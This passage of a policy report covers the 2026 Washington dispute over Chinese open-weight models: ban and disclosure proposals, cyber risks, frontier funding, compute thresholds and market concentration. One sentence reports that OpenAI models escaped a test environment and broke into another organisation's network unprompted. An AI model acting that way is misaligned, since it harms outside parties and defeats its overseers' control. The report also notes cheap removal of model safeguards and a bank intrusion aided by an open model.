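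A lasting cut-off from distillation would give better evidence of how much open models depend on it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. If that is right, Moonshot and MiniMax should fall further behind than ByteDance and Alibaba, then recover. The US restrictions on renting chips that began in November 2026 make this harder to test, because they could also slow Chinese developers.

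## Washington's 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Kimi K3 set off an argument in Washington because it was Chinese, nearly as good as the best closed models, and free for American companies to download. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the model's release had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Over the next four months, the US government considered a ban, sanctions and a disclosure rule, but adopted none of them.

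### From a possible ban to a disclosure rule

The complaint predated K3. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". That same month, two House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. In July, officials discussed banning those models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers found guilty of theft through distillation.

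Companies objected within days. On 22 July, 179 startups signed a letter against a ban, according to 虎嗅网's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 signatory organisations by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, Microsoft rents out servers, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, so all three were also defending their business.

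On 4 August the White House told AI companies which models it wanted to test before release, under a voluntary programme that follows an executive order of 2 June. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that only developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would have to submit them. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Open models, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of being approved.

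The exemption left open what to do about American companies that use Chinese models. In late August the White House was still considering a ban, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

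No ban had come by the end of October. On 18 November, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would require US companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026). Officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese developer over its models. The chip rule that took effect on 19 November limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent, but it does not restrict who may use the models they release.

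Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published their findings. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations are not binding unless Congress or the administration acts on them. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

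### Access for users, dependence on suppliers

The companies argue in their letter mainly that open-weight models widen access. Startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model "without training one from scratch", they write, and competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Cursor's Composer 2 is one example of what such access allows. Nearly half of the startups surveyed for the 22 July letter said their products depended directly on Chinese open-weight models. The survey comes from campaigners against a ban, but in October the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

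The chairmen of the two House committees see the same popularity as a danger. In 2012 a congressional committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. "What begins as cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on," the chairmen write. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

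The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A downloaded model keeps working on American servers without a connection to its developer, and Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through US-based providers. Users can still lose access to later versions, and the chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

A model is also harder for a buyer to detect than a radio mast, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Cursor's customers had to work out for themselves that Composer 2 came from Kimi. A disclosure rule would help buyers identify the underlying model, but it would not address the chairmen's other concern, that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

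Both camps want better American open-weight models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for a national effort to develop safer models, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) points out that the administration's 24-page technology strategy, published in August, does not mention open weights.

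On 12 June the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power against Anthropic. In a letter released in August by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), some senators wrote that such "ad hoc and unpredictable" treatment of American models gave companies more reason to choose Chinese ones.

### Capability that nobody can recall

The companies concede the main point against them, which is that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control". According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen add that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for "a few thousand dollars in compute".

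Over several days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese program for probing computer systems, which ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open-weight models, but it doesn't show that the attack would have failed without one.

The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is within the four to seven months that AISI had already measured, so it is weak evidence that the lag is shrinking. But the lag may be the wrong measure, because the existence of a better model does little to reduce the threat from one that can already break into a bank. CNAS argues that the risk depends on "what Chinese systems can do, not just how far behind they are".

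The companies reply that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" so that they can find weaknesses first. Closed models sometimes refuse security work, and 虎嗅网 reports that American defenders use Chinese models for tasks that closed American ones won't do. The companies add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. The senators' letter includes an example. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and broke into another organisation's network without being told to, though OpenAI could at least switch them off.

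Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how fast defenders can act. A bank with a security team can use an open-weight model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. A hospital with old software and no security team gets little benefit from the same model, while an attacker can use it against both.

A ban on using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because American companies would obey it but attackers would keep the weights they had downloaded. The risk of misuse is a better argument for testing models before release than for a ban, but Washington cannot require a developer in Beijing to do that testing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one, because a developer needs them before there are any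 weights to publish.

### Who pays for the frontier?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that cheap open-weight models cut the profits that pay for frontier training. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro did the same tasks as Claude Opus 4.5 for less than a fortieth of the cost, which makes his objection plausible.

Competition from open models can reduce a leading closed developer's research budget even if no customer leaves. Suppose the developer has $10 billion in revenue and spends $5 billion serving customers, which leaves $5 billion for research. If a fifth of its customers switch to open models, revenue falls to $8 billion and serving costs fall to $4 billion, leaving $4 billion. If it instead keeps every customer by cutting prices by a fifth, revenue still falls to $8 billion but serving costs stay at $5 billion, leaving $3 billion.

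The companies answer that customers should pay for "frontier-scale capability" only when they have a frontier problem. On that view, a leading developer still keeps the difficult work, for which it can charge more, after losing the routine work. Lower prices also leave customers with money to spend on other things, including more AI.

So far the leading companies' spending has not fallen. Anthropic's compute bill grew by more than two-thirds in the quarter when K3 came out. Its revenue growth slowed that quarter, but its accounts do not show whether cheaper models were the reason. Profits have not paid for most frontier training up to now. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, and investors covered the difference because they expected profits later. If Ball is right, the damage would appear first in how much investors are willing to lend or invest.

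His objection also applies to American open-weight models. A subsidised American rival to Kimi would take the same customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a government that wants both cheap American models and well-funded leading labs may have to fund one or the other itself.

### What high barriers do for regulators

When training a dangerous model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a regulator has only a few companies to watch. Several laws build on this by setting a threshold:

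- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.
- California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also reserves its main duties for large developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

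A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, while nobody can know in advance what the model will be able to do. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance.

These estimates from earlier sections show how the two compute thresholds would sort some recent models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
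|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | just under | no |
| Kimi K3 | about 1.9 × 10²⁵ | probably | probably not |
| Composer 2 | about 2.4 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Composer 2.5 | about 4 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

The figures for V4-Pro and K3 leave out post-training, which could easily take V4-Pro over the European threshold. K3 would need more than four times as much compute in post-training as in pre-training to reach California's threshold. So K3, the open-weight model closest to the frontier in July 2026, probably falls outside California's SB 53, although Grok 4, a weaker model from a year earlier, is well above that law's threshold.

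Better methods will widen this gap. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed to reach a given performance falls tenfold in about 27 months. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then match one that needs 10²⁶ today. Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $1.6 million at the rent and utilisation used throughout this report, and a threshold that low would cover many universities and startups.

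Compute thresholds may not cover someone who removes the safeguards from downloaded weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5,000 buys 2,500 GPU-hours, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If that is enough to remove a model's safeguards, the work takes about a three-thousandth of the European threshold. The European Commission's guidance treats a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Cursor far exceeded that limit, using about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. Someone who spent $5,000 removing K3's safeguards would use about one two-thousandth of the limit.

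Revenue is an even less reliable guide to danger. MiniMax and Z.ai report revenues in their prospectuses that are far too small for the heaviest American duties to apply, yet Z.ai's models are among the open-weight models that most worry the House chairmen.

Thresholds are still useful. Pilz and colleagues argue that the biggest spenders usually discover new capabilities first, so rules for those few companies can give everyone else a warning. If Anthropic reports that a model can attack banks, the banks have time to prepare before an open-weight model catches up. Open-weight models' recent lag in cybersecurity is long enough to fix known faults in one program, but probably not to replace a hospital's old software.

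### A few firms with a lot of power

The barriers to training frontier models make regulation easier, but they also protect the regulated companies from competition. Competition authorities have worried about this since before K3. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it more costly for OpenAI and Anthropic to change supplier, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about both developers.

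In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expected economies of scale to push the market towards concentration, though they accepted the usual counterargument that the leading developers compete fiercely. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer.

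Events since then partly support both views. The OECD counted five times as many developers in April 2026 as in January 2024, and xAI matched OpenAI's best model within about three years of its founding. But xAI needed billions of dollars to do so and is now part of SpaceX, which has also bought Cursor. Rivalry among developers is also weak evidence of competition among their suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers while renting from some of the same cloud companies, and most developers depend on Nvidia's chips.

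Open weights make entry easier at only one of these levels. A startup that downloads K3 still has to rent chips or pay someone who has them to run the model. This may be why Nvidia and Microsoft can support open weights so readily, since a cheap model takes few sales from them and may bring them more customers.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Company accounts over the next few years should show whether developers that lose customers to open models cut their research. Investigators could record which models attackers used, and whether a closed model would have refused the same requests. Testers can look for hidden behaviour in Chinese weights, although finding none would never be conclusive. Startups could report how long they take to switch models, which would show how much they depend on Chinese suppliers.

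Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose releasing a model brings $1 billion in benefits and a 1 per cent chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so someone who compares only expected benefit and damage would release it. Someone else may accept these estimates and still refuse, because nobody can undo the release and the victims would not be the people who gained from it.

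The same is true of concentration. Even if five developers compete fiercely, decisions about a powerful technology are left to five boards of directors. Amodei accepts this and proposes mandatory reviews that would put a government above the boards. The signatories of the July letter would rather have many organisations able to examine and change the models, and accept that some will misuse them. Their disagreement is partly about whom to trust, as is the chairmen's objection to Chinese models that work well and cost little. Ball's objection also depends on a value judgement, since someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome smaller research budgets.
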